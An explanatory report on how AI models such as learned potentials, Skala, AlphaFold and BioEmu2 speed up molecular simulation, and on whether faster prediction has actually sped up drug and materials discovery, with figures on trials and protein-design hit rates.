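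Simulating one millisecond of molecular motion in steps of 2 femtoseconds takes 500 billion steps. If a computer needs one millisecond to calculate each step, the simulation takes 500 million seconds, or about 16 years. Dividing the atoms among more processors can make each step faster, but it can't reduce the number of steps that must follow one another, known as the serial depth. Using a thousand computers therefore wouldn't shorten the simulation to six days, although each computer could simulate a different molecule over the same 16 years.

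Before the recent AI models, chemists partly solved this problem with Markov state models. They start many short simulations in parallel from different shapes of the molecule, count how often it changes from one shape to another, and calculate its long-run behaviour from those counts. Gastegger, Foster and colleagues (2026) point out in *BioEmu2* that the short simulations must together cover all the relevant shapes and transitions, and that the model applies only to the molecule simulated.

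Much of the simulated time is spent waiting for rare events. A protein may jiggle in one shape for a millisecond and then switch to another in well under a microsecond, and the switch is usually what the chemist wants to study. Chemists can make these switches more frequent by adding an artificial force that pushes the molecule towards the new shape, then correcting the statistics for the push, but they need to know roughly which way to push.

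### The cost of many candidates

Computers can compare candidates in parallel, but the total amount of computing is still large. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset that a team led by Meta built by running more than 140 million DFT calculations. This took 6.6 billion core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour), or about 47 core-hours per calculation, for systems of 50 atoms on average. At this rate, one calculation for each of a million candidates would occupy 10,000 cores for more than six months, or 100,000 cores for about 20 days.

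Inaccurate calculations also slow research. Luise and colleagues note that, because of errors in DFT, computer screening often sends too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large fraction fail. Making screening faster without making it more accurate may only produce a longer list to test.

### Learned potentials

A learned potential is a machine-learning model that estimates the forces between atoms in place of a quantum calculation. Researchers run the quantum calculations once to create training data, then use the trained model for every later molecule. OMol25 is the largest such dataset for molecules. It covers 83 elements and systems of up to 350 atoms, including pieces of proteins and DNA, metal compounds and battery electrolytes. The computing would have taken about 750,000 years on a single core, and Meta did most of it on servers that would otherwise have stood idle.

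Meta combined OMol25 with four other datasets, on materials, catalysts, molecular crystals and porous solids, to train a family of models called UMA on about 500 million structures. Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025), in *UMA*, describe how a calculation works:

1. The chemist supplies the position and element of each atom, the total charge, the spin (which depends on how many electrons are unpaired), and the kind of DFT calculation to imitate.
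2. The network links each atom to its neighbours within 6 ångströms, a distance of a few atoms, and updates its description of the atom from theirs. It does this several times, so information travels further than 6 ångströms in a connected molecule.
3. It converts these descriptions into a total energy.
4. It obtains the force on each atom from how the energy would change if the atom moved slightly.

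Since each atom has a limited number of neighbours, doubling the number of atoms doubles the computing time instead of multiplying it by eight. A calculation that takes hours with DFT takes the AI model less than a second. The medium-sized UMA model has 1.4 billion parameters, but the program merges them into about 50 million before a simulation starts, so the extra capacity doesn't slow down each step.

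Wood and colleagues also list the error at which a model becomes useful in each field, which is 1 kcal/mol for molecules. The newest small model, UMA-S-1.2, almost meets this for molecules with unfamiliar chemical formulas, but its error is about 1.8 kcal/mol for proteins that contain metals, which Meta deliberately kept out of the training data. UMA models do well on catalysts. For carbon dioxide in unfamiliar porous solids, which matters for capturing it from the air, their errors are about three times the useful level. All these figures are errors relative to DFT and don't include DFT's own error.

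UMA can also miss forces between separate objects. If a molecule starts 7 ångströms from the surface of a catalyst, the model doesn't link the two and calculates no force between them. It represents each value of charge and spin separately, so it may be inaccurate for values missing from the training data.

In *SO3LR Tauri*, Kabylda, Brünig and colleagues (2026) handle long-range forces differently. Their network learns the complicated interactions between nearby atoms, while physical formulas supply electrical attraction, the weak attraction between all atoms, and the strong repulsion between atoms that almost touch. They trained it on 148 million structures covering 85 elements, many of them from OMol25. Training each version took only about 400 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), so almost all the computation goes into the quantum calculations that produce the training data.

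The table shows how fast UMA and SO3LR Tauri run on a single GPU and how long each would take to simulate one millisecond of motion in 1-femtosecond steps.

| Model | Atoms | GPU | Steps per second | Time for 1 millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMA-S-1.2 | 1,000 | Nvidia H100 | 24 | 1,300 years |
| UMA-M | 1,000 | Nvidia H100 | 3 | 10,600 years |
| UMA-S-1.2 | 50,000 | Nvidia H100 | 0.2 | 160,000 years |
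| SO3LR Tauri, small | 50,000 | AMD MI355X | 29 | 1,100 years |
| SO3LR Tauri, medium | 50,000 | AMD MI355X | 20 | 1,500 years |
| SO3LR Tauri, large | 50,000 | AMD MI355X | 6 | 5,100 years |

Adding GPUs shortens these times less than proportionally, and only up to a point. For a system of 100,000 atoms, eight GPUs would cut the medium SO3LR Tauri model's time from about 3,100 years to 480. Size is now much less of a problem than duration. One GPU can calculate the forces on 2 billion atoms, approaching the number in the simplest living cell, in 52 minutes. At that rate, simulating one picosecond of motion, a billionth of a millisecond, would take 36 days.

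Learned potentials speed up the old method without replacing it. The program still moves the atoms through the same number of steps, but each step takes less computing time at roughly DFT's accuracy, so comparing candidates is faster too. UMA-S-1.2 can evaluate a 100-atom structure 53 times a second, so one GPU could evaluate a million such structures in about five hours. In practice, each candidate needs many evaluations while its atoms settle into their best positions. At 200 evaluations each, a million candidates would take one GPU about six weeks, or 50 GPUs less than a day.

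### Where learned potentials go wrong

At any point in a simulation of a billion steps, the atoms may reach an arrangement unlike anything in the model's training data, where the predicted forces may be badly wrong and the molecule may fly apart. Speed per step is therefore a poor guide to a model's practical efficiency. *UniFFBench* (2025), a test of general-purpose learned potentials, reports that the slowest model took only about four times as long per step as the fastest, but the gap in practical efficiency was more than 53-fold when the comparison included the share of simulations that ran to completion.

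One cause is that training data contain too many stable structures, because chemists mostly calculate molecules and materials close to their most stable form. Mazitov, Bigi and colleagues (2025) say in *PET-MAD, a universal interatomic potential for advanced materials modeling* that many universal models are therefore biased towards low-energy arrangements. For PET-MAD, the team at the Swiss university EPFL systematically modified stable structures to make the atoms' surroundings more varied, and used one consistent type of DFT throughout. They report that this modest model rivals the best ones on inorganic solids and is also reliable for molecules and surfaces. The fixed formula for repulsion in SO3LR Tauri has a similar purpose, since atoms that nearly collide are rare in the datasets.

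A stable simulation can still be wrong. Kabylda and colleagues simulated water at up to 673 kelvin (400 °C), and none of the simulations broke down, but at the highest temperature the simulated water was four times as dense as real water. Those runs lasted 2 nanoseconds, and the protein and DNA runs lasted tens of nanoseconds at most, so the tests give little evidence of stability over a millisecond.

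Learned potentials also inherit the errors of the calculations they are trained on. The two kinds of DFT behind SO3LR Tauri's training data have opposite errors for water. One makes it too much like ice, with a density near 0.94 grams per cubic centimetre, and the other gives 1.1 to 1.2. The team trained on both and then adjusted the mix of water examples late in training. The final density was 0.990, very close to the true value, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the team chose the late adjustment to correct a known fault in the simulated water. The simulated water molecules also spread at only about half the measured rate, possibly in part because the simulation left out quantum effects in the hydrogen nuclei.

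For 16 common liquids, the model's densities were off by 6.3% on average and its diffusion rates by 47%. OPLS4, a conventional set of force formulas that chemists developed with such liquids in mind, was off by 2.4% on density and 28% on diffusion. A year earlier, Kabylda, Poltavsky and Tkatchenko (2025), in *AI4X Roadmap*, wrote that modern learned potentials routinely do better than chemical accuracy. Both findings can be true, because a model can estimate the energy of a single structure very well and still make small, consistent errors in its forces that add up to noticeable errors in the simulated liquid's properties.

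Unlike OPLS4, which fixes the bonds between atoms in advance, the learned model SO3LR Tauri can describe reactions. For a well-known reaction that produces two mirror-image molecules, it predicted an 82% excess of one over the other, close to the 76% chemists had measured in a similar reaction. The excess depends on a difference of about 1 kcal/mol between two energy barriers, but the model's average error for the barriers in this reaction was 2.9 kcal/mol. The prediction was close because the errors in the two barriers mostly cancelled out, which a chemist can't count on with an unfamiliar reaction.

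### Learning the missing part of DFT

Skala, a model from Microsoft Research, keeps DFT but replaces its weakest part, the approximate functional. The DFT program describes the electron density at 10,000 to a million points around the molecule. Skala takes this description, passes information between the points through a coarser grid, and produces a correction factor for each point. Adding these up gives the missing part of the energy. The program then adjusts the density and calls Skala again, repeating until the density stops changing.

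Luise and colleagues trained Skala on about 400,000 energy differences, nearly all of which came from calculations at coupled-cluster accuracy or better. They first trained it on fixed densities from an older functional, which took little computing, and then for a shorter time on the densities that Skala itself produced. The researchers ran the slow calculations, whose computing time grows with the seventh power of a molecule's size, in advance and mostly on small molecules, so chemists can use Skala on a large molecule without running them again.

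On GMTKN55, a standard set of 55 chemistry tests, Skala's weighted average error is 2.8 kcal/mol, compared with 3.2 for the best hybrid functional tested and 5.6 for the best conventional functional with a similar computing time. Skala was the most accurate of the eight functionals compared on 32 of the 55 tests. For the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms, its error was 0.92 kcal/mol, within chemical accuracy, when molecules whose electrons ordinary coupled cluster describes poorly were excluded. Including them raised the error to 1.23. On a GPU, the part of the calculation that Skala handles took at most 30% longer than with a fast conventional functional, while hybrids took three to six times as long as Skala.

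Skala does poorly on some problems despite its average score. In a test that compares different arrangements of 60 carbon atoms, its error was 8.2 kcal/mol, against 2.4 for B3LYP, a functional from the 1990s. Its training data include very little on transition metals, which are central to many catalysts. They also lack molecules with strongly entangled electrons, for which ordinary coupled cluster is unreliable and good reference data are hard to produce. Skala also still uses an older formula for the weak attraction between molecules.

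Chemists can already use Skala in CP2K, a widely used simulation program. Microsoft Research's *Broadening access to Skala creates a faster path to predictive DFT* lists four more programs that will include it. *Beyond the Ground State* (2026) reports that Skala also works on some properties of solids without retraining.

Skala improves the old method only by reducing the computation needed for a given accuracy. Doubling the molecule's size still multiplies the computing time by about eight, and simulating motion would still require calculating every time step. Its largest effect on speed may be indirect, because researchers could use it to generate training data for learned potentials, as Luise and colleagues suggest. Those potentials would then be more accurate without running any slower.

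### Predicting a structure without simulating it

To find a protein's folded shape by molecular dynamics, researchers start with a loose chain and simulate it until it folds, which is far from feasible for many proteins. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the protein's sequence, the order of amino acids in the chain, without simulating the folding.

The program searches databases for related proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only alongside a matching mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close in space. The network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and refines it many times. It compares entries in threes to keep them consistent, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. A final stage turns the table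 into three-dimensional coordinates, with an estimate of how reliable each part is. In AlphaFold 2, released in 2021, this stage moved and rotated the amino acids into place. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, starts with atoms in random positions and removes the randomness step by step, which allows it to include DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded structure without running the step-by-step calculation, and each prediction takes little enough computing to repeat for millions of proteins. It could be trained to do this because biologists had spent about fifty years measuring protein structures and depositing them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Chemists have no comparable archive for most other questions about molecules, such as how quickly a drug leaves its target.

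Several groups have since published similar models that anyone can download, including Boltz-1, OpenFold3 and Protenix. BioEmu2, a 2026 model from Microsoft, predicts single structures about as well as these, and Gastegger and colleagues tested it on very large assemblies of proteins. In four examples with between 3,500 and 5,800 amino acids, the typical error in position was between 2 and 6.6 ångströms. The prediction failed for another assembly of about 4,000 amino acids, with an error of 71 ångströms. When the researchers gave the model one point of contact between two of the chains, taken from an experiment, the error fell to 5 ångströms.

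These models contain little explicit physics, so they can produce physically impossible structures. In BioEmu2's unadjusted predictions, 70% of single DNA structures and 61% of single RNA structures had colliding atoms or bonds with the wrong length or angle. Penalizing these faults during the last part of the prediction process cut the shares to 1.4% for DNA and 4% for RNA.

Even a correct protein structure doesn't show which other shapes the protein takes, how much time it spends in each, how fast it moves between them, or how a drug changes any of this. Haemoglobin, for example, carries oxygen by switching between two shapes, one of which holds oxygen more tightly.

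### Sampling shapes directly

Models called samplers are meant to answer these further questions without a simulation. They generate many structures of the same molecule, with the aim that each appears as often as it would in reality. Since the structures are independent, a thousand GPUs can generate them a thousand times as fast as one, which is impossible with the steps of a simulation.

*Seek and You Shall Fold* (2025) describes how Microsoft trained the first BioEmu, which handled single proteins. The developers started with structures predicted by AlphaFold, then used more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics, and then adjusted the model to match measurements of protein stability. At 16 years per millisecond, 200 milliseconds would take one computer 3,200 years, but many computers could share the work because the simulations were separate runs. As with learned potentials, the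 developers had to run the slow calculations only once.

BioEmu2 extends this to combinations of proteins, DNA, RNA, drugs and ions. Gastegger and colleagues compared its samples with long molecular dynamics simulations. Where both found the same shapes, BioEmu2's error in their relative energies was between 0.7 and 1.2 kcal/mol, which makes a shape roughly three to eight times too common or too rare. But for single proteins and pairs of proteins, it found only about half of the states in an equally large sample from the simulations. For proteins bound to small molecules, it found slightly more states than the simulations did.

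The older BioEmu is still better on single proteins, probably because it was trained on measured stabilities and BioEmu2 so far has not been. The comparison also measures agreement with simulations that used conventional force formulas, so a perfect score would not prove that BioEmu2 was right about real molecules. *Expanding Protein Structure Prediction into Conformational State Space* (2026), a review, calls the first BioEmu a substantial advance but adds that a wrong starting structure can make the whole set of predicted shapes wrong, citing the immune protein pro-IL-18 as an example.

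BioEmu2 can also predict motion. Given a structure and a length of time, it generates a structure that the molecule might have reached by then, without calculating anything in between. A jump of 5 microseconds takes as much computation as a jump of one nanosecond and replaces 2.5 billion simulation steps of 2 femtoseconds each. One millisecond therefore takes 200 such jumps instead of 500 billion steps.

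In one test, the researchers followed a short, floppy piece of a protein called PUMA as it attached to another protein, MCL-1. They generated 500 trajectories of 6.5 milliseconds each, more than three seconds of motion in total. PUMA bound correctly in 78% of them, and in most of those it first folded into a helix in the wrong position. In another test, an enzyme closed around the molecules it acts on in about 40% of 50 trajectories, and never closed when they were absent.

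It is unknown whether BioEmu2 gets the speeds of these events right. Nearly all the simulations used to train it on motion lasted no more than a microsecond. An event that happens about once a millisecond has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in a run that short, so the model had few examples of the slow changes that chemists most want to predict. Gastegger and colleagues checked jumps of up to 100 nanoseconds against molecular dynamics for 78 systems and found good agreement for most, though BioEmu2's motion was sometimes too fast. They describe its predictions for slower processes as "qualitative hypotheses". Rare events are still a problem, but the difficulty is now finding enough training examples rather than running the simulation.

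Artificial pushes can help here too. The researchers steered BioEmu2 towards a closed shape of one enzyme that it rarely produced unaided, then corrected the statistics to account for the steering. The correction recovers how often the model would have produced that shape unaided, but it doesn't fix errors in the model itself. The researchers also needed to know the closed shape beforehand, which they did from an experiment.

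Samplers replace the old method for finding which shapes a molecule takes and how often, and they remove the need to calculate those shapes one step after another. They don't make the underlying physics more accurate. Kabylda and colleagues consider it especially promising to have a sampler propose shapes and a learned potential calculate the energy of each one. The potential could correct the sampler's estimates of how common each shape is, and many GPUs could do this at once. It could not correct for shapes the sampler never proposed, and BioEmu2 still misses about half of the shapes for proteins.

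## Whether faster molecular prediction brings faster discovery

Predicting the shape of a folded protein is the problem in molecular modelling that AI has come closest to solving. Biologists have had AI's predictions since 2021, long enough to see how they have used them and whether discoveries came sooner.

### What biologists did with AlphaFold2

For about fifty years, finding a protein's structure took months or years of experiments and often cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021 Google DeepMind put the first 365,000 structures predicted by AlphaFold2 online for free. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, treat this release as a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for some subjects and leaves comparable ones as they were. The release gave biologists new information about only some proteins. Everyone got the predictions at the same time,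 and AlphaFold2's accuracy surprised biologists, so they could not have planned their projects around it.

The economists Hill and Stein followed research on 546,646 proteins from a curated database between 2017 and 2024. About 8% already had a structure from experiments, so a prediction added little. The other 92% got their first structure from AlphaFold2. If a lack of structures had been holding research back, work on these proteins should have grown faster after 2021 than work on the others. Hill and Stein compared growth rates rather than numbers of papers because the proteins with experimental structures already had about nine times as many papers each. Research on the two groups had followed similar trends before AlphaFold2's release, which makes the comparison more credible.

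Structural biologists, whose work AlphaFold2 seemed to replace, kept solving structures by experiment at the same rate after its release, at least until early 2024. More than 60% of the structures they submitted near the end of that period came from data collected after AlphaFold2's release, so they weren't just finishing old projects. They had good reason to continue, because about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold2 places with very high confidence are in the wrong position. It also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a biologist may need the shape the protein takes when a drug is attached. Hill and Stein add that specialists may simply prefer to keep doing the work they trained for.

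AlphaFold2 made one step of this work easier. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, biologists grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the structure from the resulting pattern. The last step is much easier with a similar structure as a template, which AlphaFold2 can provide. For proteins unlike any already solved, the share of projects using a template rose by 21 percentage points, from just under half. But the number of new structures per quarter hardly changed, presumably because other steps, such as growing the crystal, still limited the rate.

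The effect on later research was larger. Papers about the newly predicted proteins, on subjects such as their function or role in disease, rose by 16–25% relative to papers about proteins with solved structures, and by 35–40% by 2024. In one case, the structure AlphaFold predicted for Tmem81, a protein nobody had linked to reproduction, led a team studying zebrafish to suspect that it helps sperm recognise eggs. The team confirmed this by experiment.

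These percentages measure a shift in attention. The database recorded fewer papers a year about both groups after 2021, and Hill and Stein's estimates imply a fall of about 39% for the solved proteins and 29% for the others. This is probably in part because the database's curators add papers with a delay. So biologists turned towards neglected proteins, but this doesn't show that protein research as a whole sped up. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, a separate study of about 245,000 experimental structures, also found that a long decline in work on novel proteins stopped after the release.

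To see whether drug research followed, Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to each protein, one of the first steps towards a drug. They found no clear increase for the newly predicted proteins. Their central estimate is a 2% rise, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%, so they could have missed an effect as large as the 16–25% in basic research. The count also leaves out the many tests that drug companies keep private.

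Hill and Stein suggest that a protein's structure is of little use to a drug company until experiments on cells and animals have shown that the protein matters in a disease. The history of HIV drugs fits this explanation. Virologists already knew that the virus needed a particular enzyme when the enzyme's structure was published in 1989. Chemists used the structure to design molecules that block the enzyme, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first one, saquinavir, in 1995. Regulators had also shortened their procedures because of the AIDS epidemic. Biologists have yet to do these experiments for most of the proteins that AlphaFold2 covered, so AlphaFold2 may still have an effect on drugs later.

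### Designing proteins that bind

Protein designers start with a function and look for a structure that would provide it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described laboratory tests of designs by GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model. The model received the structures of five target proteins, each with the binding site marked, and wrote code to generate shapes for minibinders, small proteins that attach to a target. SolubleMPNN, a specialised model, then proposed amino-acid sequences that should fold into those shapes, and other specialised models helped choose which designs to make.

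OpenAI's research partner Onava tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 18 of the 35 were for IL-17A, a protein involved in inflammation, and only one was for TrkA. In another experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote the sequences itself. For minibinders that biologists already knew, 75 of 88 designs bound to one target, but for three new shapes only 14 of 107 bound.

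Specialised systems have higher reported hit rates. *Latent-X* (2025) gives 10–64% for minibinders, depending on the target. Anthropic's Claude models reached 27% in August 2026, with 354 of 1,320 designs binding, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. These rates are hard to compare because each team chose its own targets, filtered its designs differently and set its own standard for binding. The difference also affects cost more than time, since a laboratory can test hundreds of designs in parallel. The OpenAI result is mainly evidence that a general model can do a job that used to need a specialised one. OpenAI says that GPT-6 is still clearly weak at predicting a complete protein structure.

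Binding to a target is an early one of many conditions a useful drug must meet. Kasanmascheff points out in *OpenAI* that a protein can bind to its target without changing the target's activity. A useful drug must also leave thousands of other proteins alone, reach the right tissue and last there long enough to work, all at a safe dose. Its target must also affect the disease. OpenAI's tests couldn't examine that last condition, because companies already sell drugs against at least three of the five targets (IL-17A, VEGF-A and PD-L1). Decades of earlier research had shown that blocking these proteins helps patients.

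### A twelve-year programme with faster discovery

A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop. The table lists the main stages. The pass rates and trial times are averages for 2011–2020 from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group. The discovery time is the drug company Insilico Medicine's estimate for conventional methods.

| Stage | What researchers need to find out | Time | Share that pass |
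|---|---|---|---|
| Target research | Does this protein matter in the disease? | Varies widely | Unknown |
| Discovery | Which molecule acts on it? | 2.5–4 years | Varies widely |
| Animal tests | Is the molecule safe enough to try in people? | About 1 year | Varies widely |
| Phase 1 trial | What dose can people tolerate? | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 trial | Does it seem to help patients? | 3.6 years | 29% |
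| Phase 3 trial | Does it help in a large trial? | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulatory review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 1.3 years | 91% |

Multiplying the last four rates implies that about 8% of drugs that enter human trials reach the market. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* puts the figure at around 12% and says it has changed little in decades. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts it below 5% for cancer drugs and says their three trial phases take 10.8 years on average.

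Suppose a successful programme takes 12 years: four for discovery, one for animal tests, six for human trials and one for review. If AI cuts discovery time to a tenth and changes nothing else, discovery takes about five months and the whole programme takes 8.4 years. That is 1.4 times as fast, and even instant discovery would make the programme only 1.5 times as fast.

The savings so far are smaller. Heffernan's *AI is finding drugs faster* reports that the 22 drug candidates Insilico chose between 2021 and 2024 took 12 to 18 months each, compared with the company's estimate of 2.5 to 4 years for conventional methods. That would cut a 12-year programme by 1.5 to 2.5 years, making it 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. Not all of this saving is due to AI. Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, says that discovery normally takes about four and a half years and that doing the research in China saves roughly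 two of them, according to City News Service's *AI-Driven Drug Research Hastens Discovery, But Can It Lead to Clinical Success?* (2026).

Insilico's most advanced drug, rentosertib, shows how long the stages after discovery can take. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and Insilico credits AI with finding both the target and the molecule. Discovery took about 18 months and ended in early 2021. The Phase 3 trial began in September 2026, and the main results are due in late October 2029. Even if everything goes well, regulators will start their review about ten years after discovery began. According to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026), the trial will treat each of 320 patients for 52 weeks. Finding and enrolling them will take much of the remaining time.

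AI may also make trials more efficient, but the evidence is still limited. Heffernan describes a randomised test on the records of 355 cancer patients, in which an AI language model helped research staff judge more accurately who was eligible for a trial. It barely changed how long they took, which was 37.4 minutes per record with the model and 37.8 without it.

### More drugs from the same trials

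Better predictions could also bring drugs sooner by preventing failures. If fewer candidates failed, companies would get more drugs per decade even if trials were no faster. The table follows 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 in a decade.

| | Enter Phase 2 | Enter Phase 3 | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry pass rates | 52 | 15 | 8 |
| Phase 1 rate raised to 85% | 85 | 25 | 13 |
| Phase 2 rate doubled to 58% | 52 | 30 | 16 |

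A higher Phase 1 success rate produces more drugs only if someone pays for the extra Phase 2 trials. If companies can afford only 52 Phase 2 trials a decade, they will still get 8 drugs, though they will need 61 Phase 1 trials instead of 100 to find enough candidates. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate doubles the number of drugs, but also doubles the number of Phase 3 trials, the largest and most expensive kind.

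Fewer failures can also bring forward the first drug for a disease. Suppose companies start one programme a year against a disease, each taking 12 years and producing a candidate with an 8% chance of passing its trials. On average, it takes 12.5 programmes to get one success, so patients get the drug 23.5 years after the first programme began. Cutting discovery time to a tenth brings that down to 19.9 years. Doubling the chance of success to 16% brings it down to about 17 years, without making any programme faster. If companies also used faster discovery to start two programmes a year, patients would get the drug after about 14 years even with the chance of success still at 8%, but companies would have to pay for twice as many trials each year.

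### Scannell's case for better tests

Jack Scannell, a British drug-industry analyst, has long argued that the quality of early tests matters more than their number. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), he and his colleagues showed that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over the same period, many research tools had become far more efficient. For instance, solving a protein's structure by X-ray crystallography took at least a thousand times less labour than fifty years before. That improvement, in the same task AlphaFold2 later took over, had not been enough to prevent the decline.

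Scannell and Jim Bosley offered an explanation in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). Drug researchers choose candidates using models of a disease, such as cells in a dish, mice or computer simulations. A model's most important property is its predictive validity, which is how closely its ranking of candidates matches the ranking that patients' results would give. They found that raising the correlation between the two rankings by 0.1 can help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates.

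A simple version of the calculation shows why. Suppose the true quality of candidates follows a bell curve and a company picks whichever one scores highest in its test. The expected quality of its choice is

expected quality = r × M(N)

Here r is the correlation between test scores and true quality, and M(N) is the expected highest score among N candidates. M grows very slowly, from 3.2 standard deviations above average with 1,000 candidates to 3.9 with 10,000. The table gives the expected quality of the chosen drug, also in standard deviations above the average candidate.

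| Candidates tested | r = 0.5 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 100,000 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

If predicted and actual quality have a correlation of 0.5, screening 10,000 candidates instead of 1,000 raises the expected quality of the top-ranked candidate from 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations above average. Raising the correlation to 0.6 gives the same improvement with the original 1,000 candidates.

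Scannell and Bosley also explain why good models are hard to find. Where a model predicted patients' responses well, as with bacterial infections or high blood pressure, companies used it to develop effective drugs and then had little reason to keep using it. Diseases that still lack treatments, such as Alzheimer's, tend to have poor models. The argument's main practical weakness is that researchers rarely know how well a model's results correlate with patients' responses, because they would have to give patients both good and bad drug candidates to measure it.

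Structure prediction lets a company screen more molecules and judge more accurately whether each one will bind to the target. Screening more molecules increases Scannell's N, but judging binding more accurately improves his r only as far as binding predicts benefit to patients. If the target has little to do with the disease, even a perfect prediction of binding is useless. Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in chemistry for work on molecular modelling, said in Shanghai this year that scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients, according to City News Service.

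Some companies are trying to build models of patients. BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up, simulates human trials with virtual patients, and in July 2026 it gave Reuters its predictions for several large trials before the results were known. KSL reports that five of the first six were right, including the failure of a muscular dystrophy drug from which Novartis had expected billions in sales. The incorrect prediction was that a heart drug would work. Coin tosses would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time, so the result is promising but not proof. If such predictions hold up over dozens of trials, they would be more useful than even faster molecular modelling, because they address human trials, the stage where most drugs fail.

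### AI-designed drugs in human trials

By late 2026 companies had tested enough AI-designed drugs in people to give a first indication of whether they fail less often than other drugs. Heffernan summarises an analysis in *Cancer Treatment Reviews* which found that 129 AI-designed drugs had entered human trials by 1 March 2026, but only five of them had reached Phase 3. *Redefining drug discovery* describes a 2024 analysis in which 21 of 24 AI-designed drugs passed Phase 1. The table compares these two analyses with a third, by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, and with the industry's usual rates.

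| Source of the figures | Passed Phase 1 | Passed Phase 2 | Drugs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 analysis | 88% | About 40% | 24 in Phase 1, fewer in Phase 2 |
| *Cancer Treatment Reviews* | 78% | 19.5% | 129 in all phases |
| Oliver Wyman | Not given | 45% | 46, about half still in progress |
| Industry, 2011–2020 | 52% | 29% | All drugs |

The advantage in Phase 1 is too large to be luck. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* interprets it as a sign that AI is good at designing molecules that are safe and that the body handles well, which is mostly what Phase 1 tests. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. These results are what we would expect from Scannell's argument if AI has improved the molecules but not the choice of targets.

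The Phase 1 results may reflect easier projects rather than better drug design. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Andreas Bender and colleagues note that most AI programmes chose well-understood targets and familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely whoever designs the drug. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and supplied many of the 2024 results themselves. A fair test would compare AI-designed drugs with conventional ones aimed at equally well-known targets.

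The Phase 2 figures range from well below the industry average to well above it, so they don't support a firm conclusion. The samples are small, and the results depend heavily on how researchers count trials that are still running. IntuitionLabs (2026) cites a count of 117 AI-enabled drugs, only eight of which had completed Phase 2. Insilico would benefit from claiming an advantage, but its chief scientific officer, Ren Feng, told City News Service that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher success rate, mainly because too few have finished late-stage trials.

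Rentosertib has some of the most encouraging results. In a Phase 2 trial with 71 patients, those taking the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20 millilitres. But the trial mainly tested safety, and each group was small. Other drugs have failed for familiar reasons. The American company Recursion ended two programmes in May 2025 after disappointing Phase 2 data. Schrödinger, which designs drugs with physics-based software, stopped developing a leukaemia drug in August 2025 after concluding that the drug had contributed to two deaths in Phase 1.

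Whether the FDA has approved an AI-designed drug depends on what counts as AI-designed, and the agency keeps no record of how companies discover their drugs. In September 2026 it approved lirafugratinib for a rare bile duct cancer. Relay Therapeutics discovered the drug using laboratory work, machine learning and long molecular dynamics simulations. The simulations showed that the target moves differently from closely related proteins, and the chemists used that difference to design a molecule that blocks the target but mostly doesn't block the related proteins.

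Lirafugratinib is therefore good evidence that molecular modelling can lead to a drug that chemists might otherwise have missed. It is weaker evidence of speed, because approval came six years after the first patients received it in 2020. A conventional Phase 3 trial would have taken even longer, but the FDA accepted a trial of 116 patients without a comparison group, in which tumours shrank in 46% of patients. The agency is due to decide in early 2027 on zasocitinib, which Schrödinger helped to invent.

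### Predicted crystals

New materials don't need clinical trials, so better predictions might lead to useful results sooner. In November 2023 Google DeepMind published predictions from GNoME, an AI system that searches for combinations of elements that should form stable crystals. It proposed 2.2 million new structures and singled out about 381,000 as the most stable. A crystal counted as stable if no mixture of competing compounds had a lower energy, according to DFT calculations at absolute zero.

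*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reported that chemists elsewhere had independently made 736 of the crystals GNoME had predicted. These matches support the accuracy of GNoME's predictions, but they cover only about 0.2% of the most stable set. They also do not show how much GNoME sped up chemistry, because those chemists had not used its predictions to choose what to make.

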